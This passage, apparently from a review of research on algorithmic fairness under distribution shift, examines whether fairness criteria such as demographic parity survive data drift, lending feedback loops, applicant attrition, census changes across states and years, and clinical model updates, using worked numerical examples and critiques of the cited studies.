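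In the NWF course, the disadvantaged group's inputs drifted more than the other group's in both later periods, by 0.15 before the pandemic and 0.20 in 2020. One fairness-trained model's overall error rate was 6 points higher for the disadvantaged group before the pandemic and 7 points lower in 2020. Its equalized odds gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.05 while the difference in drift grew. With so few students, that decrease could easily be chance. But Deho and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and datasets, and conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift predicts the size or direction of unfairness.

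This is expected from the selection-rate formula, because drift changes a selection rate only by moving people across the decision threshold. The change depends on how many people cross in each direction. Suppose a lender approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group B. If the incomes of the 200 highest earners double, the income distribution changes a great deal, but the selection rate stays at 50% because the lender was already approving these people. If instead 50 people just above the threshold each lose a little income and fall below it, the distribution hardly changes, but the selection rate falls to 45%.

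The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same whether a group's incomes rise or fall by a given amount, so it doesn't measure the direction of the change. When Deho and colleagues write about the direction of drift, they mean which group changed more, and there is no reason that should predict which group gains.

Fairness can change a lot while each input's overall distribution stays nearly the same. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 loan records and compared applicants aged 40 or over with younger ones. At first, age had no relation to income. They then changed the data so that people with higher incomes tended to be younger, without changing the distribution of incomes. A model not trained for fairness relied almost entirely on income.

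| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, 40 or over | 58% | 36% |
| Approval rate, under 40 | 52% | 72% |
| Ratio, older to younger | 1.11 | 0.50 |

Checking the incomes of all applicants together would have found no drift, and the standard deviation of age would have risen only from 10 years to about 11.5. Measuring drift separately for each group, as Deho and colleagues did, would have detected the change, because incomes fell among older applicants and rose among younger ones. Motta and colleagues also changed the rule for who should get a loan. This made the model less accurate, but it can't have affected the approval rates, because the model didn't change.

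The claim that drift and unfairness are uncorrelated should still be treated with caution, because five datasets with two later sets each provide only ten drift values per model. Deho and colleagues also found that unfairness tended to be high when important inputs drifted strongly and one group drifted much more than the other, as in the NWF course. The bank fraud data showed little unfairness, and the two groups' drift there differed by at most 0.03.

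Deho and colleagues describe their result as contrary to that of *Towards Fairness Through Time* (2021), in which Castelnovo, Malandri and colleagues trained three fairness algorithms on banking data. Deho and colleagues report that those algorithms missed demographic parity one year after deployment, when the financial data of certain groups had drifted. The two findings are compatible, since drift can break parity at one bank without breaking it everywhere. The bank study bears more directly on lending, but Deho and colleagues don't say how far the algorithms were from parity.

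Other experiments have added drift too mild to be much of a test. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,881 COMPAS records into a training set and a later set with a different racial mix. By its sampling fractions, however, African Americans made up about half of both sets, and the main change was a rise in the Hispanic share from about 6% to 14%. The fairness measures also compared men with women, not racial groups. A neural network trained for fairness scored 0.94 on demographic parity, where 1 means equality, and a random forest trained only for accuracy scored 0.90, a difference that was not statistically significant.

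In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested an alarm without using a population, by setting the parity gap with a formula. The test therefore gives no information about what kind of drift would produce such a gap.

### When decisions change the population

In all these experiments the change comes from outside, but a classifier's own decisions can also change the population. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey, distinguish ordinary distribution shift from performative prediction, in which deploying the model causes the shift. In lending, the loop typically works like this:

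1. People apply, and the lender approves those whose scores are above a threshold.
2. Approved borrowers either repay or default.
3. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A rejected applicant's score stays about the same.
4. People apply again with their new scores, and the lender uses the same thresholds as before.

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, write one round of the loop as

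$$T_s(x,k)=\sum_{d}\sum_{y} q_s(d\mid x)\;r_s(y\mid x)\;m_s(k\mid x,d,y).$$

The left side is the chance that a member of group $s$ goes from score $x$ to score $k$. On the right, $q_s$ is the chance of decision $d$, $r_s$ is the chance of outcome $y$ (whether the person can repay), and $m_s$ is the chance that the score then becomes $k$. If $r_s$ and $m_s$ do not change over time, the lender's policy $q_s$ alone determines how each group's scores change from their starting point. If people can get from any score to any other and scores don't move in fixed cycles, each group's scores eventually settle into a single distribution, whatever they were at the start.

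A lender with demographic parity can lose it within one round of lending. Suppose it approves 500 of 1,000 people in each group, using a lower threshold for group B, and that 10% of the approved borrowers default in group A and 30% in group B. Assume that every default pushes the borrower below the threshold and that nobody else crosses it. In the next round, the lender approves 450 people in group A and 350 in group B. The ratio of group B's approvals to group A's is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. After another round with the same default rates, it approves 405 and 245, and the ratio is 0.60. *FairSense* (2025) describes the same danger in a lending model that has demographic parity at deployment but later becomes unfair because credit scores fall in one group.

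In this example, the lender lowers the threshold to achieve parity, but this contributes to the loss of parity because the lender then lends to more people who default. The example leaves out people who recover from a default and people whose first loan lifts them above the threshold for later ones. If enough first loans had that effect, parity could help group B catch up.

Decisions can also change outcomes without changing the inputs. Mishler and Dalmasso study this case, in which demographic parity still holds but the other two criteria can fail.

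In Mishler and Dalmasso's example of a failure of equalized odds, a model predicts home ownership from a number unrelated to anything else about the applicant. The model is useless, but it satisfies equalized odds because it predicts home ownership for about 31% of every group. If loan officers then raise their approval rate from 60% to 91% for applicants of one sex with positive predictions, the extra loans help some of them buy homes, which makes the predictions correct. Under the example's assumptions, the model's false positive rate for that sex falls from 31% to about 19%. The rate for the other sex is still 31%, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds, even though it has become more accurate.

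The proposed solution defines fairness by what would happen without the intervention. In this case, the criterion would compare predictions with whether each applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. Approving more loans doesn't change that outcome, so a model that meets the criterion at the start continues to meet it. But nobody can observe whether borrowers would have become homeowners without their loans, so the lender has to estimate it. The guarantee also requires that loans and defaults don't change people's credit scores.

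### When applicants leave

Rejected applicants may not come back, and this can make a lender look fairer. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and then 30 of the people it rejected in group B stop applying. If everyone else applies again and gets the same answer, the lender approves 40 of the remaining 70 in group B, or 57%. The parity gap drops from 20 points to 3, although the lender is not treating anyone better.

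Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated this over five rounds in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, using 4,000 artificial applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. Each applicant can see the decisions on ten others, eight of them from the same group. Applicants whom the lender correctly rejects leave. Rejected applicants who could have repaid leave if this is their second rejection in a row or if they see their own group rejected more often than the other.

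Dankloff and colleagues compared a lender that maximized only accuracy with three others. One had to satisfy demographic parity in each round, and another had to satisfy equal opportunity in each round. The third used a causal criterion, under which an applicant's chance of approval in a future round must not depend on group membership. The long-term unfairness in the table measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the effects of decisions accumulate, and 0 is perfectly fair.

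| Lender's constraint | Long-term unfairness, round 1 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 | Applicants left in round 5 | Largest gap in retention between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.24 | 15% | 27 points |
| Equal opportunity | 0.13 | 0.33 | 22% | 7 points |
| Demographic parity | 0.27 | 0.61 | 18% | 9 points |
| Causal criterion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 24% | 3 points |

By the second round, about 57% of the protected group were still applying to the unconstrained lender, compared with about 84% of the other group. The lender's measured unfairness rose from round to round, but it was lower than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave. The departures hid part of the problem, an effect Dankloff and colleagues call survivorship bias. Equal opportunity also looked fairer when people could leave. Demographic parity had the highest unfairness of all, and under it the unprotected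 group left faster.

These are preliminary results from a workshop paper, and some of them follow from how the simulation works. In every round, the unprotected group's features rise by 1.0 and the protected group's by only 0.2, regardless of the lender's decisions, so the groups would drift apart even if the lender had no effect on them. The causal criterion is also very close to the measure of long-term unfairness, so the lender trained on it could be expected to score best. More generally, an auditor cannot tell from a lender's records of its current applicants whether a smaller gap comes from better treatment or from people giving up, unless the auditor also counts how many members of each group still apply.

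### When a fairer policy pays off later

Feedback can also favor fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare lending policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. On the original data, fairer policies cost the lender more. They ask whether this is still true after each policy has changed its own population.

A lending policy can become both fairer and more profitable by approving slightly more applicants at the break-even point, where the lender expects neither a profit nor a loss. For example, if a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Suppose it approves an applicant at this point. If they repay, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 84%, and the lender earns an average of 0.84 − 4 × 0.16 = 0.20 on that loan. If they default,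 their chance falls to 60%, and the lender declines them next time at no further cost. Approving the applicant therefore brings an expected profit of zero now and 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 later. If the lender had declined them and their score had not changed, its expected profit would be zero both now and later.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that improve the position of the worst-off group without lowering any group's approval rate. If approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would, any small enough weight on fairness does worse than some larger one. Demographic parity can be reached partly by approving fewer people in the advantaged group, so for it the result also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one.

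A gain for the lender may not help the applicants. If the lender's loss counts wrong decisions instead of money, it can fall because applicants become less likely to repay. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is hard to classify. If a loan they can't afford lowers that chance to 10%, the lender can decline them next time and be right nine times out of ten.

In tests on FICO credit scores, small weights on fairness did worse than larger ones when rejecting someone cost the lender nothing. The smallest weight that did better was higher when repayment raised scores more relative to how much default lowered them. The rule for how scores respond to loans is an assumption, adapted from a 2018 model by Liu and colleagues. A real lender would have to estimate this rule from how its borrowers' scores changed after each loan, and would also need to know how rejected applicants' scores changed.

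## Census data across years and states

National surveys supply millions of real records, each with a date and a place. Researchers can therefore train a classifier on one year or one US state, test it on another, and detect much smaller changes than they could with data on a few hundred students.

For a long time, most fairness researchers used Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. They traced the data back to the original survey and showed that $50,000 was an odd cutoff. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard model classified about 85% of people correctly overall, but about 91% of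 Black people and 93% of women, largely because so few of them earned more than the cutoff.

### Five tasks, fifty states, five years

As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires them to answer. The last two columns compare a model that always gives the more common answer to one trained by gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

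| Prediction | People included | Records in 2018 | Accuracy, always the common answer | Accuracy, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
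| Commute over 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task has 255 versions, one for each combination of 51 places (the fifty states and Puerto Rico) and five years (2014 to 2018).

Ding and colleagues tested three ways of reaching demographic parity, one from each family of methods. The pre-processing method, learned fair representations, re-describes each person so that the groups look alike. Of the other two, one adds a parity constraint during training and the other sets a separate threshold for each group. Ding and colleagues report the following national results on the income task for two of the three methods. The gap is the White selection rate minus the Black selection rate.

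| | Accuracy, one national model | Parity gap | Accuracy, one model per state | Parity gap, all states combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Thresholds closed the gap. The fair representations cost 3 points of accuracy and closed hardly any of it.

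### Between states

Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap both varied widely, and either could rise or fall, both for an ordinary model and for one with thresholds fitted for parity. A model with parity in the state it was trained on could lose it in another, because a group's mix of jobs and degrees can differ between states. Ding and colleagues also ran the experiment for equal opportunity, and for parity on the other four tasks.

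The interventions' effects also varied widely from state to state, even without transfer. Learned fair representations cut the parity gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A developer who tests a method in one state therefore learns little about how it will perform in others.

A national model with parity does not solve this, because its gap is an average over states. Suppose two states each have half of the country's White workers and half of its Black workers. A model that selects 50% of White and 40% of Black workers in the first state, and the reverse in the second, has parity nationally but a 10-point gap in each state. Fitting thresholds state by state avoids this, and in the table it was also more accurate. But parity in every state doesn't guarantee national parity,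 since a larger share of one group may live in states with high selection rates. In these data the resulting gap was only 0.6 points.

### Between years

Ding and colleagues also trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on every year up to 2018. Accuracy on the income task fell slightly. The parity gap stayed "essentially constant over time", both without an intervention and after each of the three, so a classifier that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. Results were similar for equal opportunity and for parity on the other tasks, although accuracy fell on most of those tasks.

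Noise is unlikely to have hidden a change. The 95% margin of error on the national gaps in the table above is at most 0.3 points, so even a 1-point drift would have been visible.

Some of these tests were easier to pass than others, though. If the fair representations left most of the gap in place in 2014, as they did in the 2018 data, their stability means only that a large gap stayed large. The model that predicts whether people have moved is only 2 points more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer, so it probably gives most people the same answer too, which leaves its selection rates little room to diverge. The threshold method on the income task is the best evidence that trained parity can last.

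Ding and colleagues asked why a change of year affected classifiers so much less than a change of state, but did not answer the question. One likely reason is that the people were mostly the same. A 40-year-old nurse in Ohio in 2014 was usually a 44-year-old nurse in Ohio in 2018, whereas moving a classifier from Ohio to Hawaii replaces the whole population. Four years is also a short time, and the US had no recession in this period. The survey asked the same questions in the same way each year, so record-keeping did not change as it does when a hospital or bank replaces its software. Nobody used the predictions to make decisions, so such decisions could not change the population.

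National figures can also hide changes within states. Chen and colleagues trained income classifiers on single states in 2014 and tested them on the same states in 2018. In some cases, the parity gap between women and men grew and accuracy fell. They did not train these classifiers for fairness, and the samples for small states are noisy.

### A cutoff that changes its meaning

The income task uses the same $50,000 cutoff every year so that it can stand in for the Adult dataset, but inflation lowers the cutoff's real value. US consumer prices rose by about 6% between 2014 and 2018, and by about 17% between 2018 and 2022. About 24% of people in the 1994 data earned more than the cutoff, compared with about 37% of workers in the 2018 data.

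Inflation may partly explain why accuracy fell while demographic parity held. The model's ten inputs include age, education, occupation and hours worked, and none of them is in dollars. When pay rises with prices, more people with a given job and education cross $50,000, but the model keeps selecting the same people. Its errors change, but this is a concept shift, which cannot affect demographic parity because selection rates stay the same. Inflation can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on most of the other tasks, none of which predicts an amount of money. It also doesn't explain why equal opportunity was stable. That criterion depends on who has crossed the cutoff, so the newly high earners must have changed the true positive rate by similar amounts in both groups.

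A lender usually lacks this protection because its model takes the applicant's income as an input. Inflation would then raise scores in both groups, and even an equal rise can break parity.

The cutoff also complicates comparisons over longer periods. Ding and colleagues trained one model on the 1994 data and another on the 2018 data, and the gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 11.5 points in the first and 14.8 in the second. They conclude that neither larger datasets nor social progress necessarily shrinks disparities. But they had also moved the cutoff on the 1994 data from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that the size of the gaps depends heavily on the cutoff. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000, about the median, than with one near $50,000. Between 1994 and 2018, inflation and growth moved $50,000 closer to the middle of the income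 distribution, so part of the increase in the gap may come from the cutoff.

Other researchers have changed the $50,000 income threshold. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses $56,000 and calls this the median income, but if only 37% of the workers in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000, their median income must have been lower than that. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) uses each state's median income in the year in question. This removes the effect of inflation, but it also fixes the overall base rate near 50%, so one group's base rate can rise only if another's falls.

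### Bounding the loss of parity

The census experiments measure what happened in particular states and years. Chen and colleagues instead calculate a worst case. They assume that the population changes by no more than a stated amount, and calculate the largest parity gap that a fixed classifier could have in any population within that limit.

For covariate shift, they measure the change in group $a$ with the ratio

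$$\omega_a(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x\mid a)}{P_{\text{old}}(x\mid a)}.$$

If applications of some kind grow from 10% to 12% of the group's total, their ratio is 1.2. The argument then has three steps:

1. The ratio averages 1 over the old population, so the change in the group's selection rate equals the covariance between the ratio and the decision. The rate rises if the kinds of application that the lender approves have become more common.
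2. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no decision with selection rate $\beta_a$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\beta_a(1-\beta_a)}$.
3. In the worst case, one group's rate rises and the other's falls, so the two changes add up:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}}\le\text{gap}_{\text{old}}+\sum_a\sqrt{\beta_a(1-\beta_a)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_a)}.$$

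For example, suppose a lender approves half of each group, and then half of the applications in each group become 10% more common and the other half 10% less common. The standard deviation of the ratio is 0.1, so each group's selection rate can shift by 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percentage points, and the gap between the groups can reach 10 points. This happens if the lender approves exactly the growing half of group A and the shrinking half of group B, which gives selection rates of 55% and 45%.

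Chen and colleagues point out that parity is most sensitive to shift when the selection rate is near 50%. That is true of the difference between the groups' rates but not of their ratio. At a selection rate of 50%, a shift that moves each group by 5 points could produce rates of 45% and 55%, whose ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule. At a selection rate of 5%, the same amount of shift can move each group by only 2.2 points, but the rates could then be 2.8% and 7.2%, whose ratio of 0.39 is far below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

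For demographic parity, the bound holds under any kind of shift, although Chen and colleagues state it for covariate shift. Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so the proof never uses the assumption that outcomes are stable.

The bound for base-rate shift follows from the formula in which a selection rate moves by TPR − FPR points for each point of change in the base rate:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}}\le\text{gap}_{\text{old}}+\sum_a|\pi'_a-\pi_a|\,|\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a|.$$

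This bound also adds up the groups' changes as if they went in opposite directions. Suppose TPR − FPR is 0.5 in both groups and the base rates rise by 2 points for women and 3 points for men. The selection rates then rise by 1 and 1.5 points. The bound adds these and allows the gap to grow by 2.5 points, but because both rates rise, the gap grows by at most 0.5 points.

### The bounds against real changes

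To apply the right bound, Chen and colleagues first had to identify the kind of shift in the census data. They used a statistical test that scores how much each variable has shifted. Between states, the income label scored 0.0001, while hours worked scored 0.04 and race 0.26. Within a state over time, the label scored 0.1 and every input scored less than 0.01. So the difference between states looked like covariate shift, and the change over time looked like base-rate shift.

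They then compared each bound with the actual change in the parity gap between women and men, for classifiers with many pairs of thresholds. Over time, the bound was larger than the actual change, as it should be, and of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the parity bound was useful for only some of the thresholds.

The label's shift over time may be partly due to inflation. If so, it is concept shift rather than base-rate shift, and selection rates would have stayed the same instead of rising. Ding and colleagues plotted the gap between groups rather than the rates themselves, and that gap could stay constant whether or not the rates rose.

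Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about both states and years. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. In at least 80% of the 169 transfers where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for most of the loss. An income model from California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, 89% of it due to the changed relation. Across years, they found that different inputs mattered more. A model of public insurance coverage trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points by 2017, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of that.

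The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues chose transfers with large losses, and their California example transfers to Puerto Rico, which is not among the fifty states that Chen and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues' evidence on change over time comes from a different task and a longer period. The disagreement matters more for equalized odds, which holds under a pure base-rate shift, than for demographic parity, which depends only on the inputs. The 2010 to 2017 result is still a reason for caution about parity, because it suggests that inputs can change a lot in seven years, even if they changed little in four. Liu and colleagues did not report whether fairness also changed.

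A lender would also have trouble using the bounds. Before the population changes, it has to guess how large the change will be. Afterwards, it can estimate the change from new applications, but it can also run the model on those applications and measure the parity gap directly. The bounds are most useful for deciding in advance how much shift a model could tolerate, an idea behind later worst-case certificates.

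### After 2018

Ding and colleagues found stability over five calm years, and the obvious next test is the pandemic. No study seems to have trained a classifier for parity on data from before 2020 and reported its parity gap on census data from 2021 onwards. Much of the research still uses the original years. *ShapShift* (2026) draws its shifts from the 2014 to 2018 data, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses only California in 2018. Researchers with newer data have addressed other questions. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* covers ten large states and years up to 2022 but does not test a fixed model across years. Hulcelle and colleagues used 1.9 million records from 2021 to predict home ownership, and compared states rather than years.

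A pandemic may not be as harmless to parity as the years before it, because hours worked is an input to the income model. If employers cut hours more in the jobs that one group tends to hold, that group's selection rate would fall further than the other's, and parity would fail even if everyone's pay later recovered.

The closest test is by Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They trained employment models on 2013 data from 29 states, without any fairness constraint, and tested them on data from 2014 to 2019 and 2021 to 2024. They left out 2020, the year of the sharpest shock, because the Census Bureau did not publish its standard one-year estimates and released the individual records with experimental weights.

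Ceross and Zhu tested whether regular retraining narrows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by comparing retrained models with frozen ones and averaging the difference over all ten years. This average can't show whether the frozen models became less fair after 2019. The same predictions gave opposite results depending on how records were counted. When every record counted equally, retraining narrowed the gap by 0.69 points. When each record counted for the number of people it represents in the population, retraining widened the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both methods, by 0.56 and 1.06 points.

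## Medical records over time and between hospitals

The census survey uses the same questions every year, but hospitals adopt new treatments, replace their record systems and admit different kinds of patients. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients' symptoms changed so much that one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts, which led to its temporary shutdown.

Most clinical studies follow models that weren't trained to meet a fairness criterion. These studies can show how far real changes in patients and care move the rates that fairness criteria compare, but not whether a model loses fairness it was trained to have. The same changes would affect a fairness-trained model, though its rates might move by different amounts.

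### Ten years of surgery at veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift in records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three random forests, which average many decision trees, on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They did not use race as an input or impose any fairness constraint. They then checked the models by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

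Each model flags patients whose predicted risk is above a single threshold, such as 3.7% for pneumonia. The groups already differed on test data from 2013.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all patients | 77.6% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
| False positive rate, women minus men | −12.5 points | −11.4 points | −9.3 points |
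| True positive rate, women minus men | No clear difference | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Accuracy, Black minus White patients | +2.0 points | No clear difference | +1.3 points |

Accuracy was higher for women, yet the models missed more of the women who went on to have pneumonia or return to the hospital. Both would follow if the models flagged women less often. Accuracy mostly reflects false alarms here, because it equals

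$$\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}),$$

and the base rate $\pi$ is tiny. About 1% of patients died, so a 10-point fall in the true positive rate would lower the death model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A 10-point rise in the false positive rate would lower it by 9.9.

Over the ten years, the accuracy gap between the sexes widened in all three original models. Overall accuracy fell and women had started with the higher accuracy, so men's accuracy presumably fell more than women's. The gap in false positive rates widened too. When an outcome is as rare as death or pneumonia, a group's selection rate nearly equals its false positive rate, so the parity gap between women and men must also have grown in the models predicting those two outcomes.

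The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, and Davis and colleagues report a widening gap. The model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap probably closed before it opened in the other direction. The racial gap in the readmission model stayed stable, even though that model's overall performance changed the most.

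The extra false alarms may be partly due to patients becoming sicker while readmissions became less common. Heart failure rose from 10% of patients in 2013 to 12% in the later years, and kidney failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6%. A fixed model would tend to assign higher risks to sicker patients. But readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so more of the model's flags would have been false alarms. If this happened more among men, it would explain the widening gap between the sexes. The share of women among the patients also rose, from 7.6% to 11.5%, but a change in group proportions alone can't change the rates within each sex.

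Some gaps narrowed because predictions got worse for the better-served group. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 5% risk of pneumonia, about 5% get it. At first the pneumonia model was slightly better calibrated for men. Its calibration then got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap shrank. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have recorded an improvement.

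These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for multiple tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter, which is enough to measure accuracy well, but fewer than 40 of them died. A true positive rate of 80% measured on 40 deaths has a standard error of more than 6 points, so a single quarter gives little information about how often the model failed to predict deaths among women.

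### What routine updating did to the gaps

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model and recalibrated it whenever its calibration deteriorated across the whole population. Recalibration converts the old risk estimates into new ones without retraining the forest. The simplest kind raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount on a log-odds scale, and more flexible kinds fit a curve. Over the ten years, the monitoring procedure recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

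| Gap | Original model | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its first size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
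| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, so wider than without updating |

In the last row, updating improved calibration more for men than for women, which widened the gap that drift had been narrowing. The updated model served men better than the original did, so the wider gap is not a reason to skip the update.

Davis and colleagues attribute this result to the size of the male majority: men had 1,580,989 of the operations and women 158,677. An update that minimizes error over all patients gives each group a weight equal to its share. If the estimates are too high by $e_M$ for men and $e_W$ for women, the best single correction is roughly

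$$c=0.91\,e_M+0.09\,e_W.$$

If risk estimates are 2 points too high for men and correct for women, the update subtracts about 1.8 points from everybody. Men's estimates are then only 0.2 points too high, but women's are 1.8 points too low. If instead only women's estimates are 2 points too high, the average error is less than 0.2 points, which may be too small to trigger an update. Even if an update happened, it would leave nearly all of the error in place.

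Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order of risk has the same effect as changing the old model's threshold for both sexes at once, so it also can't correct a model that ranks one group badly. Such a threshold change may explain the success with readmission. Updating restored accuracy but pushed the true positive rate below its 2013 level, which suggests that the updated model flagged fewer people. Fewer false alarms in both groups leave less room for a gap between them, but the model also missed more of the patients who were readmitted.

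### Retraining on newer patients

Retraining can change how a model ranks people, so it could in principle repair more than recalibration does. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four retraining policies on data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. Bilionis and colleagues divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and did not impose a fairness constraint. These are the average parity gaps, in percentage points:

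| Retraining policy | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 22 | 15 | 28 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 16 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Random sample of all past data | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| All past data | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Of the four policies, retraining on only the latest batch had the smallest average parity gap between men and women, and the smallest average gap in true positive rates. Across education groups, it did better on average than never retraining. These results don't support Bilionis and colleagues' conclusion that retraining on only the latest batch consistently enlarges group gaps.

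Each batch also has only about 20 patients, so measured gaps of this size could arise by chance. Chance differences don't average out, because a gap counts as positive whichever group is ahead. In an extreme case, a model might flag half of all patients and never change its prediction for a patient from week to week. Two groups of ten patients would then show an average gap of about 18 points even if the model treated both groups alike.

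Retraining can also change the predictions for individuals while group rates stay the same. Bilionis and colleagues counted patients for whom more than a fifth of predictions reversed between consecutive versions of the model. This happened to 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and to 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. With so few patients, these differences are also uncertain.

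Two other recent studies retrained models for new populations, with different results. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases*, a study of prolonged opioid use, retraining improved the model's overall ranking of patients, but the disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and those with severe other illnesses. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* found little difference between the sexes before or after retraining a model of disability in nursing homes. For current disability, the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one was 0.695 for men and 0.687 for women before retraining, and 0.941 and 0.933 afterwards. Equal ranking ability does not imply equal selection or error rates, which also depend on the threshold.

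### When an update adds a new kind of data

Updating a model can create a gap between groups that no one was monitoring. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an emergency department that adds laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. Using 78,475 visits from one hospital, they compared this update with retraining the model on its old inputs. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

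| Share of admitted patients on the alert list | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with lab results |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| With lab results | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Without lab results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

After the update, the model found more of the patients who needed admission, but the gap in true positive rates between tested and untested patients grew from 19 to 37 percentage points. Doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at low risk. This is true on average, and the predicted risks for untested patients became better calibrated, but the model ranked the seriously ill patients among them lower on the list. When Siddappa and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100,000 stays at a second hospital, the share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

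The effect on racial gaps is harder to judge. Three hours after arrival, 79% of Black patients and 85% of White patients at the first hospital had lab results, so Black patients were more likely to be in the untested group, where the loss occurred. Among untested patients who needed admission, the share on the list fell from 14.2% to 3.9% for Black patients and from 19.6% to 4.7% for White patients. The racial gap in this group shrank from 5.4 to 0.8 percentage points because the model now missed almost everyone in it. Among tested patients, Black patients gained more than White patients did.

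Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients brought the overall share of untested admitted patients on the list back to 18.7% and barely worsened results for other patients. But for untested Black patients, the share recovered only to 11.7%. The policy fixed how many alerts went to untested patients as a group, but not how those alerts were divided by race. The main comparisons used random splits of the records, but training on older visits and testing on newer ones gave a similar loss.

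### Which parts of the population changed

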